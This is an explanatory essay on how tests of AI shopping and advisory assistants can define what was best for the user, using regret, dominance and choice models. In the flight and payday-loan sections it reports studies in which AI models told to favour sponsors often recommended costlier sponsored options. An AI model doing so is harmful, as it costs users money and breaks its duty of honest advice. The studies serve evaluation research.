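# Defining ground truth for what was best for the user in tests of AI advice

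## What must a test of AI advice decide, and why is there no ready answer key?

An AI advisor is a system that recommends what to buy, book, insure or invest in when a user asks. Some are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are assistants that a shop or travel site runs on its own pages. In an advisory test, an evaluator gives the advisor a user's request, the advisor recommends one or more options, and the evaluator scores the recommendation against a standard, usually called the ground truth.

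In many tests of AI, the ground truth is easy to establish. The seventeenth prime number is 59 no matter who asks or why, and anyone who doubts the answer key can redo the calculation. But a student who carries a laptop between lectures and a video editor who never moves theirs from a desk may both ask "Which laptop should I buy?" and need different laptops. Studying the laptops more closely won't show which answer is right, because the missing information is about the user.

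Some parts of a recommendation have checkable answers. An evaluator can confirm that the laptop exists, that it costs what the advisor stated and that the price is within the budget. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, the assistant succeeds only if it returns the right number of products, meets the user's need, respects preferences from earlier conversations and, where the task involves an add-on deal, keeps to the budget. Product counts and prices can be checked with arithmetic. The evaluators could also check the preferences, but only because they had made them up, using a language model to turn a list of wanted features into past conversations for the assistant to search, and no one has such a list for a real user.

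### Why the question has become pressing

Many people already shop this way. On Cyber Monday 2026, the big online sales event after Thanksgiving, visits to US retail sites through links from AI services rose 91% from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from other sources. This is good for the shops, but it is unclear what it means for the shoppers. The AI services may have matched people to products that suited them, or people who consult a chatbot may mostly have decided to buy something already.

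Meanwhile, the same products have begun to carry ads. Google put ads into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would soon test ads in ChatGPT (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*), and the tests began in the United States on 9 February (OpenAI help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*). By the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). On 21 October, OpenAI reported more than 100,000 advertisers, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though only those on the free and cheapest plans may see ads (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

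A company in this position has a conflict of interest because it owes users good advice but may earn more if they choose an option that isn't the best one for them. This conflict does not show that the advice is bad, and companies can take steps to stop revenue from influencing it. OpenAI states that it labels ads, places them below the answer and runs them on separate systems, and that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's replies. Other arrangements keep advertising and advice less separate. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models instructed to favor sponsoring airlines, and the sponsored ticket was always the more expensive one.

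In its January announcement, OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT's responses would follow from what is "objectively useful". To hold the company to this, an outsider would have to say what was useful to a given user on a given occasion, which is most of the difficulty in testing AI advice.

### Option set, utility and regret

The option set is all the products, plans or actions the advisor could have chosen, including buying nothing. An advisor that picks the best of five extended warranties has still advised badly if the user would be better off without a warranty.

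Evaluators have to decide how wide the set of options should be. If it includes everything on sale, an advisor can fail by not finding a good product. An evaluator who includes only what the advisor's search returned doesn't penalize a poor search. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of shopping advice in 17 retail domains, avoided the problem by saving 1,603 product records in advance and giving the models no access to the web, so every model worked from the same evidence.

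Utility is a number that orders options by how good they are for one user. Write *U*(*x*) for the utility of option *x*, *S* for the option set and *a* for the option that the advisor recommended. Regret is then the utility of the user's best available option minus the utility of the one recommended:

regret(*a*) = max over *x* in *S* of *U*(*x*) − *U*(*a*)

Regret here is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the recommended one, and does not describe how the user feels. It is zero when the advisor recommends the best option and positive otherwise. If a user's utilities are 10 for one hotel, 7 for a second hotel and 0 for staying at home, recommending the second hotel gives a regret of 3.

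The regret of 3 depends on the particular numbers chosen as utilities. If the utilities only rank the options, they could as well have been 10, 9 and 0, which give the same ranking, and the regret would have been 1. A ranking is enough to tell which recommendation was best, but to tell how bad the others were, or to add up losses over many users, the evaluator needs a unit that means something, such as money.

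A test of AI advice has to settle what the options were, how good each was for the user, and how to score how far the advice fell short of the best option. Only the second, how good each option was for the user, has no ready source.

### Why nobody can look the utilities up

A test of AI advice has no ready answer key partly because users' preferences differ. Dai and colleagues point out that even the right item of clothing to recommend can depend on the wearer's age, gender and style, on the occasion, and on whether the item is a gift. Suppose a light laptop is best for 60% of the people who ask and a powerful one is best for the other 40%. If the key is written for the typical user and lists only the light laptop, the test will mark an advisor wrong each time it correctly recommends the powerful one, and will give full marks to an advisor that recommends the light one to everyone.

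People also have to weigh quality against price, because nearly everyone wants more quality for less money, but better products tend to cost more. Two sensible people can disagree about how much extra to pay for better quality, if only because one of them is richer or will use the product every day.

An experiment by Zac and Gal shows how this complicates even a careful study. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. Some participants used ordinary online search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people toward more expensive products. Participants who used a chatbot spent more, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average. The products they bought had about the same Amazon ratings as everyone else's, so Zac and Gal conclude that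 the chatbots raised prices without improving value.

The finding about spending is solid, since the participants were spending money they could have kept. The finding about value depends on Amazon ratings, which are averages over other buyers. Those buyers may have judged the shirt by the standards of cheap shirts, and their ratings could easily fail to reflect a better fit or a longer life. Even if the ratings had gone up, the researchers would still have had to determine whether the improvement was worth a euro to the person who paid it.

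An AI advisor also lacks full knowledge of the user's preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI systems that recommend or buy on a person's behalf as proxy consumers, and compares telling such a system what one wants to writing a complete contract. Just as contracting parties cannot foresee and write down every contingency, a shopper cannot write down a preference for every combination of features. A product with ten features, each of which comes in three versions, has 59,049 possible configurations, too many for anyone to rank. Users seldom state even the preference that would help the advisor most, which is how much they are willing to pay for something better.

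The information a user has given the advisor may also be out of date. One case in *CARTBench* involves a gift whose deadline has passed, a limit of one bag, and a hospital list and a feeding plan that are both unknown. An advisor that guesses the unknowns may name suitable products by luck, and an answer key made up of product names would give it full credit. Dai and colleagues decided that such open-ended needs have "no unique ground-truth product set", so instead of a product key, experts wrote 1,328 criteria for 169 cases, including whether a reply left open what the user had not yet settled. In the first full run, three of the ten models met more than 90% of the criteria for required behavior, but none met more than 45% of the criteria for high-quality help with the decision.

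This is a reasonable approach, but it largely shifts the problem to the experts, who must now know what good advice looks like. They took their principles from excellent replies in completed orders, a sample that almost certainly excluded replies that rightly persuaded a customer not to buy anything.

### Four meanings of "best for the user"

Suppose an evaluator somehow knew everything about a user. There would still be a choice to make about what "best" means, and an insurance case brings this out. A woman is going hiking in the mountains for a week. She asks an advisor for the cheapest policy that pays hospital bills abroad. There are three policies:

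- For $20, one pays hospital bills and nothing else.
- For $35, another also covers her phone.
- For $60, the last pays hospital bills and the cost of a mountain rescue.

The $20 policy fits her request. If she browsed by herself, she would pick the $35 one, because she is still annoyed about losing a phone last year. She doesn't know that neither policy covers a helicopter rescue from a mountain. If she did, she would choose the $60 policy. In the end, she has a pleasant week, breaks nothing and comes home with her phone, so she would have been best off buying no insurance.

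The four answers match distinctions that philosophers of AI already draw. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel separates several things an AI system might be meant to follow, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists them as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. What fits the request covers instructions and intentions. What the user would choose corresponds to revealed preferences, meaning the preferences a person's behavior shows. What she would choose if she understood the policies corresponds to informed preferences, and what turns out best for her comes closest to interests. Values, in the sense of moral principles, concern more than the individual user, so a test of what was best for that user can mostly leave them out.

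| Meaning of "best" | Policy in the hiking case | What the evaluator would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the request | $20, hospital bills only | What she asked for and what she meant by it |
| What she would choose | $35, with phone cover | What she does when nobody advises her |
| What she would choose if informed | $60, with mountain rescue | What she would do if she understood the policies |
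| What turns out best | None | How the week went |

None of the four is obviously the right one. Requests are the easiest to check, but people ask for the wrong thing, and Gabriel notes that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Evaluators can observe choices, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* objects that the preferences behind them may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (limited to what the person could expect to get). People also choose differently when a seller presents the same options differently. In such cases "what she would choose" has no single answer, and economists have built a theory to deal with them.

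A natural alternative is to judge the advice against the informed choice, which *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, paraphrases as what I would want "if I were rational and informed". The woman in the example never becomes informed, so no one can observe that choice. Someone has to work out what it would have been and how much she should be supposed to know. If she knew enough to foresee an uneventful week, she would buy nothing, and the informed choice would be the same as the choice made in hindsight.

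Hindsight is a poor standard for judging insurance advice. It would count against any advisor that recommended a policy to someone who never made a claim, and most people who buy a policy never make one. Hindsight works better for a chair or a mattress, because a month of use gives the buyer lasting evidence of whether it suits them, and luck matters less.

Existing tests differ on this point, often without comment. The benchmark table in *PACEShop* (Lyu et al., 2026) includes ESCI, in which people labeled how relevant products were to about 97,300 US search queries, and OPeRA, which records what real shoppers saw and did in 692 sessions. Relevance labels measure how well a product fits the request, while recorded behavior is evidence of what the user would choose. An advisor could score well on one and badly on the other, as in the hiker example, and both scores would be correct.

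### The headphone example

A user wants headphones for under $200 and has told the advisor nothing else. Three pairs are available, each with a quality score out of 10. One pair's seller is a sponsor, meaning it pays the company behind the advisor to promote its product.

| Option | Price | Quality score | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | 7 | No |
| B | $150 | 8.5 | No |
| C | $160 | 8 | Yes |

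The user can also keep the money. The evaluator must decide which recommendation to count as right and how much worse each of the others is for this user.

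## When is one option better for every user?

Headphones C cost $10 more than headphones B and have a lower quality score. Anyone who prefers higher quality and a lower price should choose B over C, so an evaluator can mark a recommendation of C as wrong without knowing anything else about the user. Economists say that B dominates C, meaning that B is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

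An evaluator only needs to know which direction of each feature people prefer to apply this standard. The evaluator writes each option as a list of features *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, measured so that higher is better (a price of $150 becomes −150). Option *x* dominates option *y* if *x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every feature *i* and *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ for at least one. Any utility function that rises with every feature then ranks *x* above *y*, however the user weighs price against quality. Neither option dominates if they differ on a feature that matters to users but has no agreed direction. For example, some people want red headphones and others want black ones, so if color matters, a red pair cannot dominate a black pair at any price.

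Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A costs $60 less and B scores 1.5 points higher. Some sensible users will choose A and others B. No option dominates buying nothing either, since it is cheaper than all three pairs. The economist Kelvin Lancaster called the set of options that no other option dominates the "efficiency frontier". For this user, C is the only option not on the frontier, so the evaluator can score only a recommendation of C.

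The evaluator can also set a lower bound on the regret from C. A user who gets C instead of B pays $10 more for worse headphones, so their regret is at least $10. It may be higher, since the lost half point of quality is worth something and A might suit this user even better than B.

### A cheap flight and an expensive one

Wu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test whether AI models would put a sponsor ahead of a customer. They told each model that it was an assistant on a flight booking site and asked it to favor three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two economy flights. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, while the other cost between $500 and $699.

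The study covered 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer background. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Changing the wording of the request to favor sponsors made no significant difference. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest lowered the rate for many of them, but the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were often above 90% even then.

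These results count as bad advice only if the cheaper flight really was better for the customer. Wu and colleagues wrote the customer's utility from buying ticket *k* as

*U*ₖ = *V*ₖ − *c*ₖ / *w*

where *V*ₖ is the value of the flight to the customer, *c*ₖ is its price and *w* is the customer's total wealth. Dividing by wealth makes each dollar matter less to a richer person. The advantage of the cheaper flight is then

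*U*(cheap) − *U*(expensive) = [*V*(cheap) − *V*(expensive)] + [*c*(expensive) − *c*(cheap)] / *w*

Wu and colleagues treat the two flights as about equally valuable, so the first bracket is zero. The second is positive at any level of wealth, so the cheaper flight is better for every customer. Suppose the tickets cost $600 and $1,350. The cheaper flight's advantage is 750/400, or about 1.9, for the poorest customer in the study, who has $400, and about 0.004 for the richest, who has $200,000. Recommending the more expensive flight harms both customers, but on this measure it harms the poorer one 500 times as much.

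On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with high-status jobs and 49% of those in more precarious circumstances. The difference might reflect an assumption that a surgeon will hardly notice the extra $750. Even if that makes the harm small, it is not a reason to recommend the more expensive flight.

### Were the flights really equal?

If the flights differ in value, the expensive one is the better choice whenever *w* × [*V*(expensive) − *V*(cheap)] is more than the $750 difference in price. That product is the most the customer would pay for whatever makes the expensive flight better. A rich customer is more likely than a poor one to be willing to pay $750 extra, so the answer key is least reliable for the customers who got the sponsored recommendation most often.

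The flights were similar but not identical. Arrival times in Mumbai ranged from 14:10 to 16:25, and the Swiss flight had two stops while all the others had one. In a trial with KLM as the sponsor and Swiss as the alternative, the customer who paid more would land 80 minutes earlier and make one stop fewer, so strictly speaking, neither flight dominates the other. The design set the price gap at $501 or more. Most people would not pay that much extra for those advantages, but a few would.

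The airlines also differ in ways that the flight list left out, such as food, legroom and reputation. Because the sponsors were drawn at random, with every airline equally likely to be chosen, better airlines did not systematically end up as the expensive option, and airline quality cannot explain a sponsored rate of 83%. But randomization balances the airlines only over many trials. In a trial where Emirates is the expensive option, a customer with years of Emirates loyalty points may still be better off choosing it.

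It would still be hard to defend the models on this ground. They were given only the customer's reason for traveling and a line about the customer's job or home life, with nothing about loyalty points or favorite airlines. Without evidence that the customer preferred the sponsor, there was no good reason to recommend paying at least $501 more. The equal-value assumption is not exactly true, but the test still works because the price gap is so large, which would not be the case with a gap of $20. An evaluator worried about the assumption could also keep both flights fixed and change only the sponsor. This would show whether sponsorship affects the advice, but not which flight is better.

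Wu and colleagues ran a variation in which the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket. The models recommended the more expensive, sponsored ticket in 21% of trials on average. The value of the flights hardly matters when the customer can't afford one of them, so this lower figure is in some ways stronger evidence of bad advice than the higher ones.

The set of options is a separate weakness of the test. One customer hopes to attend a concert in Mumbai that same night, but every flight on the list lands the following afternoon. The best advice would be to point this out and perhaps to book nothing. The model's instructions were to suggest a flight and, in some trials, to add nothing else, so a model that recommended the cheaper flight got full credit even though the customer would miss the concert.

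### What went wrong in the replication

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2026 on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. The main finding therefore does not depend on the original choice of models.

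Maier and colleagues' first attempt produced a very different number, 4.7%. A second language model, the judge, was supposed to read each reply and record which flight it recommended. They had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software labeled every reply "unclear".

The replicators found two more faults of this sort. Some models returned their answer in a field that the software did not read, so it stored a blank reply. The other fault affected an experiment in which the customer had already chosen an airline and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. The judge could see the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original study. All three faults were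 in the replicators' own first version, which they blame on the original paper's description because it left out details such as the judge's output limit.

Even with the faults fixed, the sponsored rate still depended on which model judged the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, it was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with an open-weight judge and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The answer key was the same each time, but the judges differed on what the replies had recommended. Requiring the advisor to return a flight number would avoid most of these differences.

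Maier and colleagues also found that adding a short request to the customer's message, for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, cut the average rate for the ten models from 47% to 1%. This is useful for travelers, but it is weak evidence that tables improve advice, because the customer had told the model to pick the same flight that was in the answer key.

### Health plans that lose in every case

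An employer can offer health plans that differ only in what employees pay. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied the choices of 23,894 employees at a US company whose plans differed only in the premium (the fixed price of the insurance) and in cost-sharing (how much of the medical bills the employee pays). Most of the employees chose a dominated plan, meaning that another plan on the menu would have cost them less whatever their medical bills. The excess spending equaled 24% of the premiums they paid.

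Two made-up health plans show how this can happen. The high-deductible plan costs $1,400 a year after tax and has a $1,000 deductible. The low-deductible plan costs $2,000 a year after tax and has a $500 deductible. In both plans, the employee pays medical bills up to the deductible, and the insurance pays everything above it.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, high deductible | Total cost, low deductible | Extra cost of the low deductible |
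|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,400 | $2,000 | $600 |
| $750 | $2,150 | $2,500 | $350 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,400 | $2,500 | $100 |

The low-deductible plan costs $600 more than the high-deductible plan and can save the employee at most $500, so we can tell it is worse without predicting the employee's health. A hiker's best travel policy, by contrast, depends on whether she needs a helicopter. Caution is no reason to choose the low-deductible plan either, because it leaves the employee poorer even in the worst year.

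The best defense of the low-deductible plan is timing. An employee with no savings may find it easier to give up $50 of pay a month than to come up with $1,000 in the week after an accident. This concern is sensible, but the table, which adds up the whole year, leaves it out. To count the low-deductible plan as wrong for everyone, an evaluator would have to show that such employees could pay the $1,000 in installments or borrow it, at a cost below the extra premium.

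Even so, most of the employees probably didn't have this reason. Brooks and Hamman (2018) found a similar pattern at another workplace, where the majority did not enroll in the dominant plan. Among employees who answered questions about health insurance correctly, 35% still enrolled in a dominated plan. Forgetting to switch doesn't explain these choices, because employees who had to make an active choice did no better than those who could let last year's plan carry over.

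If an evaluator had used the employees' most common choices as the answer key, an AI advisor would have failed for recommending the cheaper plan. For plans like these, calculating the costs is a better way to determine what was good for the user than looking at what the user chose.

Such menus are fairly common. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) compared high- and low-deductible plans across US employers and estimated that the high-deductible plan was financially dominant at roughly half of the firms. Choosing it would typically save an employee over $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk. An AI advisor that helped people choose a workplace health plan would often face such menus, and a test could score its advice on them.

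### When the analyst has left something out

Two groups of economists have argued at length over how to tell a mistake from a preference. They studied Medicare Part D, the US program through which older people buy prescription drug insurance from private companies. Between 2006 and 2010, the average buyer could choose from more than 40 plans, which differed in more than cost.

In 2011, Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber reported in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* that over 70% of buyers could have spent less without taking on more risk. They also fitted a statistical model of how buyers weigh a plan's features, and estimated from it that poor choices cost buyers the equivalent of 27% of their spending on premiums and drugs.

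Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making*, replied that many of these buyers may have been paying for something the analysis ignored. They used government records to count how many buyers from 2006 to 2010 had chosen a plan on the frontier, then repeated the count with longer lists of features.

| Features that count | Buyers whose plan was on the frontier |
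|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8% |
| Expected cost and its variability | 27% |
| Expected cost, variability and an official quality rating | 41% |
| Expected cost, variability and brand | 79% |

Buyers' choices are the same in every row, but the share who seem to have made a mistake falls from 92% with the shortest list of features to 21% with the list that includes brands.

Brand has such a large effect because Ketcham and colleagues treated it like the color of the headphones. They assumed no agreed ranking of insurance companies, so a plan could be dominated only by another plan from the same company. They let brand count because companies differ in customer service, in which pharmacies they work with and in whether a patient needs approval before getting certain drugs. In a 2006 survey, 90% of buyers said the company's reputation was important or very important to their choice.

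Abaluck and Gruber (2015) replied in *The Robustness of Tests for Consumer Choice Inconsistencies* that a test like this can hardly find a mistake. Each feature added to the comparison gives a bad plan another way to avoid being dominated. A plan that costs thousands of dollars more is no longer dominated if its quality rating is slightly higher. Once brand counts as a feature, the test can't treat choosing one company's plan over another's as a mistake, however much money the other plan would save. They also found that among buyers whose company offered a dominated plan in 2006, 38% chose one, compared with the 46% expected if they had picked at random from the company's plans.

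Ketcham and colleagues point out that the share had fallen to 23% by 2010, while the figure for random choice was still 46%. This is good evidence that more buyers were avoiding the clearest errors, but not that they were losing less money, because a few large errors can cost more than many small ones. Abaluck and Gruber found in other work that buyers' forgone savings had grown.

Abaluck and Gruber then tested possible missing features one at a time. They left out everyone who got drugs by mail, and added measures of how many pharmacies each company covered and how many of a buyer's drugs needed approval. The estimated losses barely changed. This weakens the case for those explanations, but an unmeasured feature could still account for the losses.

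When the two sides make the same assumption, they roughly agree on the losses. Ketcham and colleagues showed that about two thirds of the original 27% came from treating whatever the model could not explain as a mistake. If the unexplained part is a real preference, the loss in 2006 falls to about 9% of costs, or $125 a person. Abaluck and Gruber's own calculations put it at 9.4%, or $134, when both brand and the unexplained part count as real preferences. Their preferred estimate, which counts neither, is 19.6%, or $272. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count them, and choices alone can't settle that, because a buyer who trusts a company for good reasons and one who picks a familiar name out of confusion can make the same choice.

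### How large would the missing feature have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a missing feature can estimate how much it would have to be worth to explain the user's choice. Ketcham and colleagues did this and concluded that, for the median buyer, a brand preference worth $47 a year was enough to justify the chosen plan. If so, most of the apparent mistakes could reflect ordinary preferences.

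Abaluck and Gruber showed that Ketcham and colleagues' calculation was wrong. Suppose a buyer picks plan A. Plan B costs $10 less and carries less risk, and plan C costs $500 less and carries the same risk as A. Ketcham and colleagues compared the chosen plan with the most expensive plan that dominated it. Here that is B, so their method gives a saving of $10. But the buyer also turned down C, which is justified only if A's unlisted features are worth at least $500 more to the buyer than C's. When Abaluck and Gruber used the largest available saving instead of the smallest, the median saving rose from $47 to $166.

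This is correct, and it also applies to AI advice. An evaluator who wants a lower bound on the regret from a dominated recommendation should compare it with the cheapest option that dominates it. Comparing it with a dominating option that is only slightly better can make a very bad recommendation look only slightly bad.

The other obvious approach is to estimate from people's choices what each feature is worth to them. Ketcham and colleagues tested the 2011 model by adding counts of certain characters in encrypted plan codes, which buyers never saw and so could not have cared about. According to the model, buyers would pay about as much for some of these characters as for most of the real financial features. Abaluck and Gruber objected that the codes were not random and might be related to something real, such as when a plan joined the program. In their own data, the real features were nearly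 always worth much more than the characters. But if the codes do stand in for something real, the model omitted it, so the criticism is still partly right.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (Keane, Ketcham and colleagues, 2019) developed a way to split the unexplained part of choices into preferences and errors. It found that average losses were small, but larger for people with dementia or depression. Two of its four authors had been on the same side of the earlier dispute. *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers, 2019) estimated that offering fewer plans would harm most buyers, which suggests that many plans suit some buyers even though they look poor on average.

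### How much advice can dominance score?

An evaluator of AI advice can avoid some of this dispute by choosing the cases. The safest cases offer the same thing at two prices, such as one hotel room on two websites, one fare with and without a needless booking fee, or two insurance policies with the same terms from the same company. Even then, the evaluator should check the return policy and the reliability of the seller. The evaluator can also invent the products and state that the listed features are the only differences, which rules out outside factors such as a user's loyalty points with an airline. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since an advisor may handle imaginary airlines differently from those in its training data.

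A summary score can hide differences that matter to some users. The headphones' single quality score, for example, may be an average of scores for sound, comfort and the microphone. B could have the higher average while C has the better microphone, which may make C the right choice for someone who spends all day on calls. The Medicare figures show the same problem on a larger scale. The share of buyers on the frontier was 41% using one official quality rating and 79% using brand instead, because a single rating cannot reflect what different people want from an insurer.

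Dominance also becomes rare as the number of features grows. Suppose two products differ on *k* features, and each product is equally likely to be better on each feature, independently of the others. The chance that one product dominates is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is one in two with two features and one in 512 with ten. In real markets, price makes dominance rarer still, since sellers charge more for better products. But an option on a longer menu is more likely to be dominated, because it has more rivals.

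Even a product that seems clearly bad has to be compared with the user's alternatives. Wu and colleagues described users in financial trouble to models instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans. Every model they tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. This is alarming, and in most cases surely bad advice. But one of the users needs insulin for a younger brother and can't afford it. An expensive loan is better than no insulin, so recommending one is wrong only if the user has a better way to get the insulin, such as a cheaper loan or a charity. The evaluator has to name that alternative and check that it was really available to the user.

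Where dominance applies, an evaluator can use it to confidently judge a recommendation wrong, but never to judge one right. An advisor that told everyone to buy nothing would avoid every dominated product, and so would one that always named the cheapest product on the page, as long as no other product had the same price. Both would be useless to a user who would gladly pay for better sound. To score A against B, the evaluator has to know whether 1.5 points of quality are worth $60 to this user.

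## How can price be weighed against quality when users differ?

Headphones B score 1.5 points higher than A and cost $60 more, or $40 per extra point. B is therefore better for a user who would pay more than $40 for each extra point, and A is better for a user who would pay less. In economics, a person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up for a stated improvement.

Suppose half of the people who ask would pay $20 a point and the other half would pay $70. For the first group, 1.5 points are worth $30, so B's extra $60 leaves them $30 worse off than A would. For the second group, 1.5 points are worth $105, so B leaves them $45 better off. The average of $45 a point makes B the answer, although nobody in this example values a point at $45. As with the laptops, any single answer fails some users, in this case half of them.

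Willingness to pay also puts a dollar figure on each mistake:

| User would pay | Regret from A | Regret from B | Regret from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a point | $0 | $30 | $50 |
| $70 a point | $45 | $0 | $45 |

For the $70 group, A is exactly as bad a recommendation as C, though only C is dominated. Dominance alone implies that the regret from C is at least $10, but if every point is worth the same to a given user, it is at least $30. A user who values a point at exactly $40 loses $30 by getting C instead of either A or B. Users who value a point at more than $40 lose more than $30 compared with B, and those who value it at less lose more than $30 compared with A.

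Whether to buy at all depends on what the user already has. Suppose a user's old headphones would score 6. If the user values each point at $70, A adds $70 of quality for $90 and B adds $175 of quality for $150, so only B is worth buying. At $20 a point, neither pair is worth buying.

### Working backward from choices

The $20 and $70 are invented. Economists usually estimate such figures for real people by fitting a random-utility model to the choices people make. Daniel McFadden developed the standard version while studying how people travel to work, and shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics partly for it.

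The model assumes that each person picks the option with the highest utility, and it splits that utility into a part the analyst can calculate and a part the analyst can't see:

*U* = *V* + *ε*, where *V* = *βq* − *αp*

Here *q* is the quality score, *p* is the price, *β* is the weight the user puts on a point of quality and *α* is the weight on a dollar. The last term, *ε*, covers everything else that affects the choice, such as how the headband fits or whether the user likes the brand.

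Because the analyst can't see *ε*, the model treats it as random and predicts only the probability of each choice. If the *ε* of each option is an independent draw from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option *i* has a simple form called the logit:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / [sum over all options *j* of exp(*V*ⱼ)]

The main reason for choosing this curve is convenience. In *Week 4*, a set of university lecture slides on the model, Woerman justifies the curve by its simple formula and warns that its predictions about switching between products may be unrealistic.

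A user in the $70 group might have *β* = 1.4 and *α* = 0.02. Then *V*(B) − *V*(A) = 1.4 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 60 = 0.9, and the logit formula gives a 71% chance of choosing B. For a user in the $20 group with *β* = 0.4 and the same *α*, the difference is −0.6 and the chance is 35%.

Willingness to pay is the ratio *β*/*α*, since a price rise of that many dollars cancels one extra point of quality. For the first user, it is 1.4/0.02 = $70. Doubling both weights would raise the chance of choosing B from 71% to 86% but leave the ratio at $70. The user's choices would follow price and quality more consistently, but the user wouldn't care more about quality relative to money. Analysts therefore compare ratios between studies rather than the weights themselves.

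We can't tell from the model whether the 35% of $20 users who pick B are making a mistake or have a good reason that the analyst didn't record. The Medicare economists disagreed about the same question.

### Where the weights come from

Purchase records are one source for the weights users give to price and quality. The analyst lists the options each buyer had, with their prices and features, and finds the weights that make the actual purchases most probable. Market shares can serve the same purpose when individual records are missing.

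Purchases are useful evidence because people spent real money on them. But McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, points out that an analyst typically sees each person choose in only a few market situations, often just one. Past prices cover a limited range, and shops sell only some of the possible combinations of features. If every pair of headphones with a good microphone also has good sound, purchases can't show how much buyers value the microphone on its own.

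Researchers can break such links in a survey. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train describe choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose from hypothetical menus designed to resemble a market. The researcher sets the features and prices, so a respondent might see B at $150, then at $120, then with a worse microphone. An older kind of conjoint analysis is less useful here. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) argue that it is generally inconsistent with the economic theory of demand and unsuitable for measuring welfare.

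In a 2015 survey, Masiero and colleagues asked hotel guests in Hong Kong to choose between rooms. The guests' choices implied that a harbor view was worth HK$771 a night (about US$99), each additional floor HK$22, and the right to cancel HK$122. Business travelers valued the view at HK$906 and leisure travelers at HK$726. An evaluator could use figures like these to decide when a room with a view is worth its price.

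People in such a survey don't have to pay, so they can overstate what they would spend, and McFadden warns that their answers can shift with context and framing. Stated preferences remain controversial among economists, particularly for things that have no market, such as clean beaches. Headphones and hotel rooms are easier cases because people have bought similar things before. A researcher can also carry out one of a respondent's choices with real money, much as Zac and Gal let shoppers keep what they didn't spend.

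A model can forecast a market well even if some of its weights are wrong. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. Errors that cancel out in a total are harmless to a planner but matter a great deal to an evaluator who needs to know whether a particular traveler would rather walk or drive.

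### Estimating a spread of users

A logit model with one *β* and one *α* treats all users as identical except for random noise. The mixed logit model lets the weights differ from person to person. It calculates a choice probability for each kind of user and averages these probabilities, weighted by how common each kind is. With half the users at $20 and half at $70, the predicted share for B is the average of 35% and 71%, or 53%.

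McFadden and Train's *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* proves that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes. This flexibility doesn't guarantee that the data will reveal the right mix of users. B would also have a 53% share if every user valued a quality point at about $44. Raising B's price to $200 would barely distinguish the two cases, because the predicted share would be 32% with two groups and 30% with one. The analyst needs many choices at different prices, preferably several from each person.

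The difference matters for an answer key. If everyone is at $44, B is right for everyone, with a gain of about $6. If there are two groups, B is a $30 mistake for half the users.

A mixed logit can also help place an individual user in a group. If a user bought B in the past, the odds that they are in the $70 group are 71 to 35, so the probability rises from 50% to 67%. Three such purchases would raise it to 89%, provided that the unrecorded reasons for buying B were different each time. One in nine users with that history would still be in the $20 group.

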